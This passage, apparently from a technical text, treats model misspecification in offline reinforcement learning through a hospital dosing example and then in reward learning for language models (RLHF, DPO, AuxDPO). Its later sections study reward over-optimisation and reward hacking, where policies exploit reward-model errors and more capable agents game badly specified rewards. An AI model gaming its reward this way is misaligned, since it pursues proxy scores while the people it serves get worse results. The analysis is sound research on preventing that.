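| Bound on regret | Measure of error | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
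| MOReL term as quoted by Fellows and colleagues | Total variation | 2.8% | 0.25% |
| MOReL term in the original, by Kidambi and colleagues | Total variation | 5.6% | 0.51% |
| Twice the bound of Lobel and Parr | Total variation | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Limit of Theorem 3 with C = 1, by Fellows and colleagues | Divergence in nats | 0.029 | 0.0029 |

Whether a model passes the last of these thresholds depends heavily on γ. The straight line that fitted the rise in blood pressure at the recorded doses had a divergence of 0.0044, and the noise almost hid its errors. With γ = 0.99, the limit of Theorem 3 for an ε_miss that large is about 120% of the maximum regret. For the model that understated a fatal reaction tenfold, which had a divergence of 0.0014, the limit is about 72%. With γ = 0.9, the two limits fall to about 42% and 24%.

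Fellows and colleagues consider their bound tighter as γ approaches 1, because it grows with 1/√(1 − γ), whereas the MOReL term grows with γ/(1 − γ). But their bound measures model error in nats and the MOReL term measures it in total variation, so comparing growth rates alone is misleading. If the model's only fault is a slightly shifted Gaussian mean, 0.0029 nats corresponds to a total variation of about 3%, and the newer bound tolerates errors about 12 times as large as the quoted MOReL term does. If the model instead assigns zero probability to a collapse that could happen, the divergence is infinite and the newer bound is useless, however small the risk. Twice Lobel and Parr's bound would still be below the maximum regret for a missed risk of up to 1% per hour.

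### Why the bounds are not predictions

All of these figures are upper limits on regret. At an error of 0.25% per step and γ = 0.99, the quoted MOReL term equals the maximum regret, while twice Lobel and Parr's bound gives 40% of it. The difference comes from how the bounds are derived. Even the tighter figure assumes that every error pushes in the most harmful direction, that a real patient whose state diverges from the simulated one never matches it again, and that the lost reward is always as large as possible. If a patient's pressure tends to return to normal, as with b = 0.5 above, many forecast errors shrink over time. Talvitie points out that such bounds count every wrongly predicted state as a complete loss, even when the model assigns it a sensible reward.

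*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a result far better than the worst case. A planner that maximises predicted return inside a learned model had to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned from the actual state at every step.

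A hospital needs more than a favourable average, so the bounds would be most useful to it as a guarantee. Doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives a limit on regret. To keep that limit below 10% of the maximum regret at γ = 0.99, the model's total variation error must be below about 0.05% for every state and dose. An outcome with a probability of 0.05% appears about once in 2,000 records, so the ward would need many thousands of records for each combination of state and dose, including combinations that the doctors avoided. For most learned models, these bounds therefore cannot show whether a dosing policy is safe or dangerous.

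Replanning each hour from the measured pressure would limit the build-up of forecasting errors on the ward too, but it would not correct a wrong estimate of a dose's effect. The single-dose example involves no long forecast, yet the program recommends 4 units every time it uses the straight line. If it had used a curve with a squared term, fitted to the same three logged doses, it would have recommended 2.

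## Why more logged data does not correct the error

The log in the single-dose example contained no patient who had received 4 units. With more records, including some at that dose, a reader could see that the dose does not work, but a program that fits a straight line to the records would still not recommend the right dose.

### A log that includes the worthless dose

Suppose a share p of the patients in the log received 4 units, and the doctors divided the rest equally among 0, 1 and 2 units. The true average benefits are 0 for 4 units and, as before, 0, 3 and 4 for the other three doses. With unlimited records, the best-fitting line has

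slope = (4 − 21p) / (2 + 27p).

| Share of the log at 4 units | Slope | Predicted benefit of 0 units | Predicted benefit of 4 units | Recommended dose | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 8.33 | 4 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.67 | 0.59 | 7.27 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.57 | 3.19 | 4 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.14 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 1%, a log of 10,000 patients includes 100 who received 4 units. They gained nothing on average, but the line predicts a benefit of about 7.3. A log of a million patients would include 10,000 such cases, and the prediction would be the same, because least squares weights each dose by its share of the log, which is still 1% for 4 units. Lowering the line at 4 units would worsen the fit for the other 99% of patients.

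The slope is negative only when p exceeds 4/21, or about 19%. The recommended dose is then 0 units, which is also worth nothing. A sloped line is always highest at one end of the dose range, so no value of p makes 2 units the recommendation.

### How least squares amplifies a small miss

The class of straight lines includes the flat line that predicts a benefit of 2 for every dose. This line is off by at most 2, so its squared error is at most 4 under any policy. At p = 1%, least squares selects the sloping line instead, because its average squared error on the log is 0.8, compared with 3.0 for the flat line. But under a policy that always gives 4 units, the sloping line has a squared error of 53.

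Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification amplification. They write ε∞ for the smallest worst-case (uniform) error that any function in the class achieves. C is again the largest density ratio. For a class of K functions and n records, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the least-squares fit satisfies, up to a constant factor,

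squared error under the new policy ≤ C × ε∞² + C × log(K/δ)/n.

More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. In the dose example with p = 1%, C is 100 for the policy that always gives 4 units.

Amortila and colleagues also prove that the factor C is exact for least squares in the worst case. Their proof uses a class of only two functions, and the ward could face a similar choice between two formulas. Suppose formula A is off by 1 for every patient, while formula B is exactly right for 99% of the patients in the log and off by 9.9 for the other 1%. The average squared errors on the log are 1 for A and 0.98 for B, so the larger the log, the more certain it is that least squares will choose B. If the new policy applies only to the kind of patient in that 1%, B has a squared error of 98, while A's is still 1.

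### A regression that avoids the amplification

The same paper proposes a method called disagreement-based regression, which does not need to know the new policy. It works as follows.

1. Take two functions from the class, a candidate and a rival. Keep only the records on which their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, usually 3ε∞.
2. On those records, add up the candidate's squared errors, subtract the rival's, and divide by the size of the whole log. The subtraction cancels, on average, the random variation that neither function could predict.
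3. Repeat this with every possible rival, and give the candidate its worst result as a score.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

For formulas A and B, ε∞ is 1 and τ is 3. On 99% of the log, the two differ by only 1, which is less than τ, so the method ignores those records even though B is exactly right on them. On the other 1%, they differ by at least 8.9. B's score is 0.01 × (98 − 1) = 0.97. A's score is 0, from the comparison with itself, so the method chooses A for its lower score.

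In general, the squared error under the new policy is at most 17ε∞², plus a constant times C × log(K/δ)/n. With unlimited data, the chosen function is within τ + ε∞ = 4ε∞ of the truth on essentially all situations the log covers. Squaring this gives 16ε∞², and the analysis adds one more ε∞². The density ratio C now affects only the second term, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

The guarantee requires bounded outcomes and predictions, a finite class, and an average outcome in a given situation that is the same in the log and after deployment. C must also be finite, so the method cannot help with doses that the doctors never gave. The user needs an upper limit on ε∞ to set τ, although an extension of the method can choose τ from the data. The most demanding condition is that a single function in the class must be close to the truth everywhere. If the best function is close only on average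 over the log, the full amplification can occur for any method that must return a function from the class.

The method's main drawback is computational. It has to compare every candidate with every rival, and discarding records makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, so Amortila and colleagues doubt that anyone can compute it efficiently for large classes. They can reduce the factor of 17 to 10, but the error then shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. They also leave open how common the problem is in practice.

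The guarantee would be too loose to be of much use for the ward's straight lines. With ε∞ = 2, it allows a squared error of 68, and least squares at p = 1% does better. The flat line has the smallest uniform error, but it rates every dose the same. Preventing amplification keeps predictions from becoming much worse than the best the class can achieve, but it does not let the class rank the doses correctly.

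The gain can be larger for treatments that last many hours. Amortila and colleagues put their regression into a standard value-based algorithm and prove that the part of the regret caused by misspecification is at most of order ε∞/(1 − γ). The existing bound for the original algorithm is √C times as large, or 10 times as large when C is 100. The result assumes that the class is nearly Bellman complete and that the log covers every policy the class can produce. Some theorists use a weaker measure of coverage, which only limits how much the errors of functions in the class can grow between the log and the new policy. Under that measure, earlier lower bounds imply that any algorithm that avoids amplification needs an impractical amount of data.

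### Reweighting the log

A developer who knows the new policy can more simply weight each record by its density ratio. For a policy that always gives 4 units, this counts only the records at 4 units, and the fitted line correctly predicts a benefit of 0 at that dose. If the ward repeated this for each recorded dose, it would get benefits of 0, 3, 4 and 0, and would choose 2 units. But it would only be averaging the results at each dose, so the straight line would add nothing to the answer.

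The disadvantage is that most of the log no longer affects the estimate. In a log of 10,000 patients with p = 1%, the estimate for 4 units depends on only 100 of them. *TILT* (2026) found that exact weighting deteriorated rapidly in simulated regressions with 1,024 labelled records as the two distributions moved apart, because the weights became more variable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also found that weighted least squares did poorly under a stronger shift in its simulations with misspecified models. Ordinary least squares remained competitive when records were few and noisy, and stronger correction became more useful as the noise fell.

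More data can help a reweighted fit by reducing the variance that the weights cause. But this only works for doses that appear in the log, and the program has to refit the model for every policy it evaluates. For treatments lasting many hours, weighting whole stays also leads to the curse of horizon, where the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Values that depend on other values

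Estimating long-run values adds another source of amplification, because the value of a state depends on the estimated value of the next one. Suppose the ward summarises each chart as a score and uses the one-parameter formula

value = θ × score.

Every logged record starts from a score of 1 and leads to a score of 1.1 an hour later, and the log has no records of what happens after that. The average reward in the first hour is 0.05, and γ is 0.9. The Bellman equation gives

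θ = 0.05 + 0.9 × 1.1 × θ,

so θ = 5. The estimated values are 5 for the first state and 5.5 for the second.

Suppose the true values are 1.4 and 1.5. They also satisfy the Bellman equation, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.4. The formula can almost represent them, because θ = 1.38 is within 0.02 of both. But the estimates are 5 and 5.5, which are too high by 3.6 and 4, and the larger error is 210 times what it would be with the best θ. A different algorithm would not solve the problem. If the formula were exactly right, the same records would imply true values of 5 and 5.5, so any method that is correct in that case must be wrong in this one. More records of the same transition would not distinguish the two cases.

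Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, study how small this amplification can be with unlimited data. They define the approximation factor as the estimate's error divided by the smallest error of any function in the class. In ordinary regression, least squares achieves a factor of 1 when errors are weighted by how often each input appears in the log. When a linear function is used to estimate the values of a fixed policy, the smallest achievable factor depends on the log and on whether the program can distinguish individual states.

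| States in the log | What the program sees | Factor for average error over the log | Factor for worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly only some | Scores, or individual states | Can be infinite | Can be infinite |
| All | Only the scores that the formula uses | Can be infinite | 2/(1 − γ) |
| All | Individual states | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.99, the finite factor in the second row is 200. The program can reach a factor of 1 in the last row by ignoring the formula and learning a separate value for each state. The amount of data this requires grows with the number of states, which makes it impractical for detailed patient charts.

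For average error, two quantities determine how large the factor is in the first two rows. One measures, roughly, how often logged states lead to states that the log rarely or never contains. The other measures how close the fitting equation is to having no unique solution. In the ward example, the terms in θ on the two sides of the equation differ by only 1%, so a small error has a large effect. Either quantity alone can make the factor infinite. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which chooses parameters that satisfy the Bellman equation on average over the log, is within a constant factor of the best possible method over most of the range where amplification is severe. A better algorithm could therefore remove little of the remaining error there, which comes mainly from the class and the log.

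### Hard problems with a correct model class

Very large errors can occur without misspecification. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) studied linear value functions under two favourable assumptions. The linear class contains the true value function of every policy, and the data cover all d input features (the numbers that a linear function multiplies by its parameters) as evenly as possible. They prove that estimating a policy's value over H steps can still require on the order of (d/2)^H records.

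The construction includes one special state at each step that never appears in the log. The linear formula requires its value to be √(d/2) times the value of the ordinary states, where d is the number of features, so any error in estimating the ordinary states grows by the same factor. That estimate becomes the target for the step before, where the error grows again. With 8 features, the error doubles at each step. Over 24 hourly decisions, it grows about 16.8 million times, and the number of records required is on the order of 4²⁴, or roughly 280 trillion.

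This is estimation error rather than misspecification. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the standard regression method is correct on average but has an enormous variance, whereas the straight line for the single dose converges to a wrong answer. A hospital with a few thousand charts could not rely on its estimate in either case, but the remedies differ. Wang and colleagues show that a modest number of records is enough if the log closely matches the new policy, or if the class is also Bellman complete. Enlarging the class just to include the true value function would not help, because the class already contains it.

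### Limits that apply to every learner

The straight line and the two formulas fail because of how least squares selects between functions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) gives another example, in which a larger log makes the choice of the wrong treatment more certain. In a version set in the ward, mild and severe cases are equally common, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Mild patients earn 7/8 on a low dose and 3/4 on a high one. Severe patients earn 1/8 on the low dose and 0 on the high one. The low dose is better for both groups, but the doctors give it to a quarter of mild patients and three quarters of severe ones.

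The program chooses between two formulas that both ignore severity. The first predicts 1/8 for the low dose and 0 for the high one, which ranks them correctly. The second predicts the averages in the charts, 5/16 for the low dose and 9/16 for the high one. The second fits better, with an average squared error of 0.11 compared with 0.28, so the program gives everyone the high dose. In a small log, the first formula could fit better by chance. With 100 patients, the probability of this is below 1 in 5,000, and it falls exponentially as the log grows.

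Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every possible learner, including those that do not use the model class at all. It covers problems with one decision per patient. Let ε be the smallest average squared error that any of the K functions in the class achieves on the log, R the largest reward, N the number of records and C a limit on the coverage ratio. If ε is at most R²/(32C) and N is at least C × log₂K, the authors can construct a set of problems in which every learner faces at least one true reward function with

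expected regret ≥ (1/48) × (√(C × ε) + R × √(C × log₂K / N)).

The first term does not shrink as N grows. It comes from many types of patient for whom the class predicts the same reward for two doses, although one is better. The doctors choose one of these doses only once in C cases, and all the prediction errors are on that rare dose, so they add little to the average error. For example, with C = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.0003, the predictions for the rare dose are off by about a quarter of the reward scale. The log has an average of only about 0.4 records of that dose per type of patient, too few to tell which types it helps. The first term is then 0.0036 by the printed formula, and the proof gives a stronger figure of about 0.03.

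The theorem's construction adds new types of patient as the log grows. If the number of types stayed the same, a learner could eventually use the added data to record how each dose performed for each type, without relying on the class. The theorem is also compatible with the guarantee for disagreement-based regression, which starts from the uniform error rather than the theorem's average squared error on the log. Lee and colleagues calculate that the uniform error in their construction is √(2Cε), so the first term is of the same order as the uniform error.

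Steier considers offline learning with both a wrong model class and partial coverage a frontier problem that seems to need fundamentally new techniques. Existing pessimistic algorithms handle limited data and poor coverage if the model class contains the truth, and other bounds allow for a wrong class if coverage is good. Disagreement-based regression allows for both misspecification and uneven coverage, but it does not solve Steier's problem because it still requires some data on everything the policies might do, and nobody has an efficient way to run it.

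### What online data would change

If the ward could try the recommended dose, the staff would soon see that it failed, but refitting the straight line still would not lead them to the right dose. Suppose the original log contains 10,000 patients, split equally among doses of 0, 1 and 2 units, and the program refits the line after adding each new patient. It would give 4 units to 2,353 patients before the slope turned negative. It would then recommend 0 units, but the poor results at that dose would soon turn the slope positive again. The program would alternate between 0 and 4 units indefinitely, and no new patient would benefit.

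The ward could use new data more effectively by changing the dose gradually and fitting the line only to recent patients. If it started with doses of 0, 1 and 2 units, the line would have a slope of 2, so the ward would move up to 1, 2 and 3 units. The benefits of those doses are 3, 4 and 3, so the new line is flat and the ward has no reason to move away from 2 units. The model class is still wrong, but the line only has to show the right direction over a small range of doses, and the ward collects fresh data on that range.

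Wang and colleagues report that, under their two assumptions, a learner needs only a moderate number of samples if it can run its current policy and observe the resulting returns. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy prove a bound on the average regret per episode in online learning. More episodes lower this bound only to a floor of order ε∞ × H, where H is the number of steps. The floor does not grow with the coverage ratio.

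New data can be especially useful when coverage is the only problem. In Steier's example, which uses a 10-by-10 grid of positions, 5,000 episodes of random movement fail a coverage check for a learned policy. The check requires an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that the reweighted log is equivalent to) of 200, but it is 74 at the worst step. After 200 more episodes that mostly follow the learned policy, it rises to 312. The program learns a separate value for each position, so it has no misspecification to correct.

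## When the reward model cannot represent the true reward

The ward's staff wrote a formula for the reward, but for many goals nobody can write one. A doctor may be sure that one patient's treatment went better than another's without being able to put a number on either. For these goals, developers collect such judgements and fit a reward model to them.

### Learning a reward from judgements

If the judgements are ratings, such as scores from 1 to 10, fitting the reward model is ordinary regression. If they are comparisons, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every outcome has a hidden reward r and that

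probability of preferring A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two outcomes with equal rewards each win half the time. An outcome whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 4 wins 98%. The program chooses the parameters of r that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences in reward affect the choices, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether both outcomes were good or both were poor. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a rating of how much better the preferred outcome was, and prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

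Suppose the ward uses comparisons to learn the benefit of a single dose, and its reward model is c × dose. The true benefits of 0, 2 and 4 units are 0, 4 and 0. If the doctors compare only patients who received 0 and 2 units, they prefer the result of 2 units 98% of the time. The fitted c is then 2, and the program recommends 4 units. If they compare only 2 units with 4, the fitted c is −2, and the program recommends 0 units. When the data contain both kinds of comparison, the more common kind determines the sign of c. Both recommended doses have a true benefit of 0, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not correct the recommendation.

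Developers of language models use the same method. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses. They then train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is usually the language model as it was before this training, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from it. During the second stage, the policy produces many new responses, which the reward model scores instead of people. If the set of comparisons is fixed, people give no new judgements before deployment, so this is offline learning. The policy can exploit errors in the reward model just as a dosing policy can exploit errors in a dynamics model.

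### A reward class tied to the policy class

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Its derivation has three steps.

1. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives response a to prompt s with probability π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s). Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one.
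2. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(s, a) = β × log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β × log Z(s).
3. Judges compare two responses to the same prompt, so Z(s) cancels when we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of each recorded choice then depends only on the policy, and the program can fit the policy to the choices directly.

Every policy has an implicit reward, β × log(π/π_ref), so the class of policies determines the class of rewards. The first step assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy for any reward. Viano and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and note that it is standard, but it cannot literally hold for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the model has perhaps 8 billion parameters to set all their probabilities.

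In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when the true reward lies outside the implicit class, DPO with unlimited data selects the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to the judges' true choices in KL divergence. The divergence weights each pair of responses by how often the data set compares it. As with the straight line fitted to blood pressure, the weights affect the result only when the class excludes the truth. In DPO, they can then determine which response the policy comes to favour.

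The example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it chooses each response a third of the time and earns an average reward of 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. No value of θ makes both of them more likely than response 3.

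Suppose almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The judges prefer response 1 in 73% of them, because its reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the implicit rewards of the three responses, measured relative to response 3, are θ, −θ and 0. DPO reproduces the judges' choices by setting θ to 1, which gives response 2, the best response, an implicit reward of −1 and ranks it last. The table gives the exact solutions for β = 1 under four mixes of comparisons.

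| Comparisons in the data set | θ | Probability of response 2, the best | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 against 3 | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 |
| 80% 1 against 3, 10% for each other pair | 0.31 | 24% | 0.91 |
| Each pair equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| Only 1 against 2 | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, the order reverses once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the data. With the same one-parameter policy and an accurate reward model, RLHF would set θ to about −1. The policy would then choose the best response 66% of the time, and its average reward would be 1.42.

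The failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons and exact solutions, so neither a shortage of data nor a failure of training explains it. Coverage is also good in the usual sense, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues use this example to show that a coverage condition proposed in earlier work does not guarantee that DPO finds the best policy.

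### Repairing DPO with auxiliary variables

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, builds on the observation that when RLHF uses a large β, the policy stays close to the reference and many different reward functions lead to the same small change in its parameters. In the example, this change depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards, or any amount to response 3's reward, does not affect it.

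AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response and restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution. In the example, adding adjustments of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can therefore represent the true reward, and θ is −0.5 for any of the last three mixes in which the data determine it. If judges compared only responses 1 and 3, however, the adjustments alone could account for every choice, and θ would be undetermined. AuxDPO's result therefore doesn't depend on how often judges compare each pair, but it still requires comparisons that connect responses 1 and 2. The match with RLHF is also only approximate when β is small. At β = 1, AuxDPO earns 1.20 and RLHF earns 1.42.

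For a real data set, the method adds two auxiliary numbers per comparison and a penalty that keeps them close to the permitted directions. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using two data sets. RewardBench V2 contains preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, which they converted into preferences by treating the correct answer as preferred. They trained the models either on part of the same data set or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference data set.

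AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data. The gap was often largest when the training data came from a different source than the test questions. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered its accuracy in five of the ten subjects the paper lists. Another method, IPO, did better than AuxDPO in one setting with a smaller model.

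These results show that AuxDPO is useful, but they are weaker evidence that misspecification caused DPO's errors. The auxiliary numbers might also compensate for mislabelled comparisons, and the experiments do not measure how far the true reward is from the implicit class. A test of capacity gives the misspecification explanation some support. When the researchers trained only a small part of the network, AuxDPO's advantage was substantial, and accuracy generally rose as they trained more of the network. Most of that improvement came before the trainable share reached 75%.

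### Rewards for states that do not exist

A reward model can also fail because of errors in the dynamics model. Talvitie studied this in 2018 with the shooting game described earlier. The player loses 1 point per shot and gains 10 points for hitting a target, or 20 for a bullseye. The real game displays an explosion when a bullet hits, but the dynamics model gets the explosion's shape wrong and produces impossible images.

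A hand-written reward function that is right for every real image may still give a score of zero to a model-generated image with an incorrectly drawn explosion, because the function looks for a correctly drawn one. A planner that uses this function then misses the reward for hitting a target.

Suppose the ward's dynamics model always forecasts a pressure 10 mmHg too high. A reward model that applied the true safe range of 65 to 85 mmHg to these forecasts would score many patients wrongly, but one that treated forecasts of 75 to 95 mmHg as safe would score all of them correctly.

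Talvitie's training method produces reward models of this second kind. It runs the dynamics model and the real game side by side with the same actions, pairs each simulated state with the real game's reward at that step, and fits the reward model to these pairs. The accompanying theorem applies to deterministic environments and to simulated action sequences chosen without looking at the state. It bounds the error in predicted return by the discounted sum of the differences between real and simulated rewards. The bound has no separate term for errors in the predicted states, so a wrong image doesn't increase it if the reward predicted from that image is correct.

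In the experiments, a planner chose each move by simulating random play. Planning with the flawed dynamics model failed under the hand-written reward function, even after special training had made the simulations more stable. A reward model fitted only to real images did poorly. Combining the stabilised simulations with the new reward training gave results comparable to planning with a perfect model.

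The method cannot be used on the ward in its current form, because running the model alongside a real patient means trying the actions on that patient. The closest offline substitute would be to simulate the doses in an old chart and pair each simulated state with the reward recorded for that hour. This would correct the scores only along courses of treatment that doctors had already chosen. The doctors' choices also depended on how the patient was doing, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

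### Larger reward models and over-optimisation

A policy can earn ever higher scores from a reward model while its responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored those policies with the gold model. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, then stalled or fell.

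*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews this work and reports that larger proxies led to higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested. It also reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model under DPO and similar methods, in which the policy doubles as the reward model. Extra capacity may explain both findings by reducing misspecification. But larger networks may also generalise better from the same comparisons, which would reduce estimation error, and the findings do not separate the two effects.

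Greater capability does not always help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites work in which more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward, earning higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than weaker agents. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that reward models that generate text to evaluate a response do not necessarily become more resistant to over-optimisation as their reasoning improves.

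The amount of preference data also sets a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let M be the number of comparisons, p the share of responses that suit a given prompt, and K the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy. They prove that for any policy

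gain in average reward ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The argument for the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the program can do no better than choose the best response from those of the 2M that suit the prompt. This bound holds however the comparisons are used, so a larger reward model cannot exceed it. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. A policy that moves far beyond K = log(pM) gains nothing under this bound and risks over-optimisation.

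Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The best gold score grew approximately with √(log M) for all three proxy sizes. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new policy, and they did not use human judges. The theory's assumption of independent rewards is also restrictive, because a real reward model can learn from one response about similar ones.

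### Staying close to a reference policy

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses that the reward model scores accurately. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true value plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

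Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance that the learned reward's error exceeds x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. A new policy could produce such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average learned reward would rise by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only 0.08 nats. If it instead produced responses with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses, the average learned reward would rise by at least as much and the divergence would fall to 0.0013 nats. In both cases the policy would behave almost exactly as before, so the average true value could stay almost the same. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

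Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when errors are heavy-tailed and true values are light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it. The theorem does not show that training will find these policies, and capping the learned reward rules them out. If the errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the divergence penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, so light tails alone do not guarantee this improvement.

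In tests of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. Using the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results cover only two models, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors.

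For heavy-tailed errors, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more strongly penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the numerical example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats for both policies, so making the errors rarer and larger no longer lowers the penalty. The paper's guarantee covers errors with somewhat lighter tails than those in this example. In its experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than KL did.

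Another option is to make the reward model itself cautious about unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the KL penalty greatly helped policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on a pessimistic one did better without it. Theory is little help in choosing among these options when the reward class is wrong. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* that most guarantees for learning with a KL penalty assume realizability. Their own bounds allow for a wrong class, but they apply to a learner that collects new data as it goes, and their main guarantees require knowing the size of the error in advance.

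### Good policies from wrong rewards

One large study, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), seems to contradict the concern about wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on standard offline data sets. For many of the agents, they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The experiments covered five algorithms, three simulated walking robots and 15 tasks for a robot arm.

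On several data sets for a one-legged hopping robot and a two-legged walker, two algorithms with strong built-in pessimism still learned good policies from all three kinds of wrong reward. A few of these policies outperformed the ones trained on the true reward. They also kept the robots upright longer than the policies that had produced the data did.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism and how the data were recorded. In the hopper and walker data, a run ends when the robot falls, so long runs tend to be good runs. The data contain nothing about what happens after a fall, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything missing from the data. It therefore learns actions that keep the robot in recorded situations for a long time, which in these tasks means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

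The theorem requires three conditions. The log must cover the situations that the best policy would meet, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have a "positive bias". Data has a positive bias if any policy that stays within the logged situations and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. The class of wrong rewards may exclude the true reward.

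The good results disappeared when the data lacked this bias. All runs of a third robot, the half-cheetah, last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. Agents trained there on wrong rewards usually did no better than the policies that produced the data or a direct imitation of them. On hopper and walker data from a mixture of policies, agents could behave in many ways without leaving the range of the logged data, and the wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the true one. More varied data can therefore make a wrong reward more harmful, although they also allow a better policy when the reward is right. The choice of algorithm also mattered, as CQL, a widely used method, failed almost completely on the walker data with wrong rewards.

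On the ward, this effect would not help with the single-dose decision. Doses of 0, 1 and 2 units all appear in the log, so staying within the log does not favour any of them. If the sign of the reward were reversed, a program limited to those doses would choose 0 units, the worst of the three. A preference data set for a language model poses the same problem, because each prompt calls for one response and no later state follows it.

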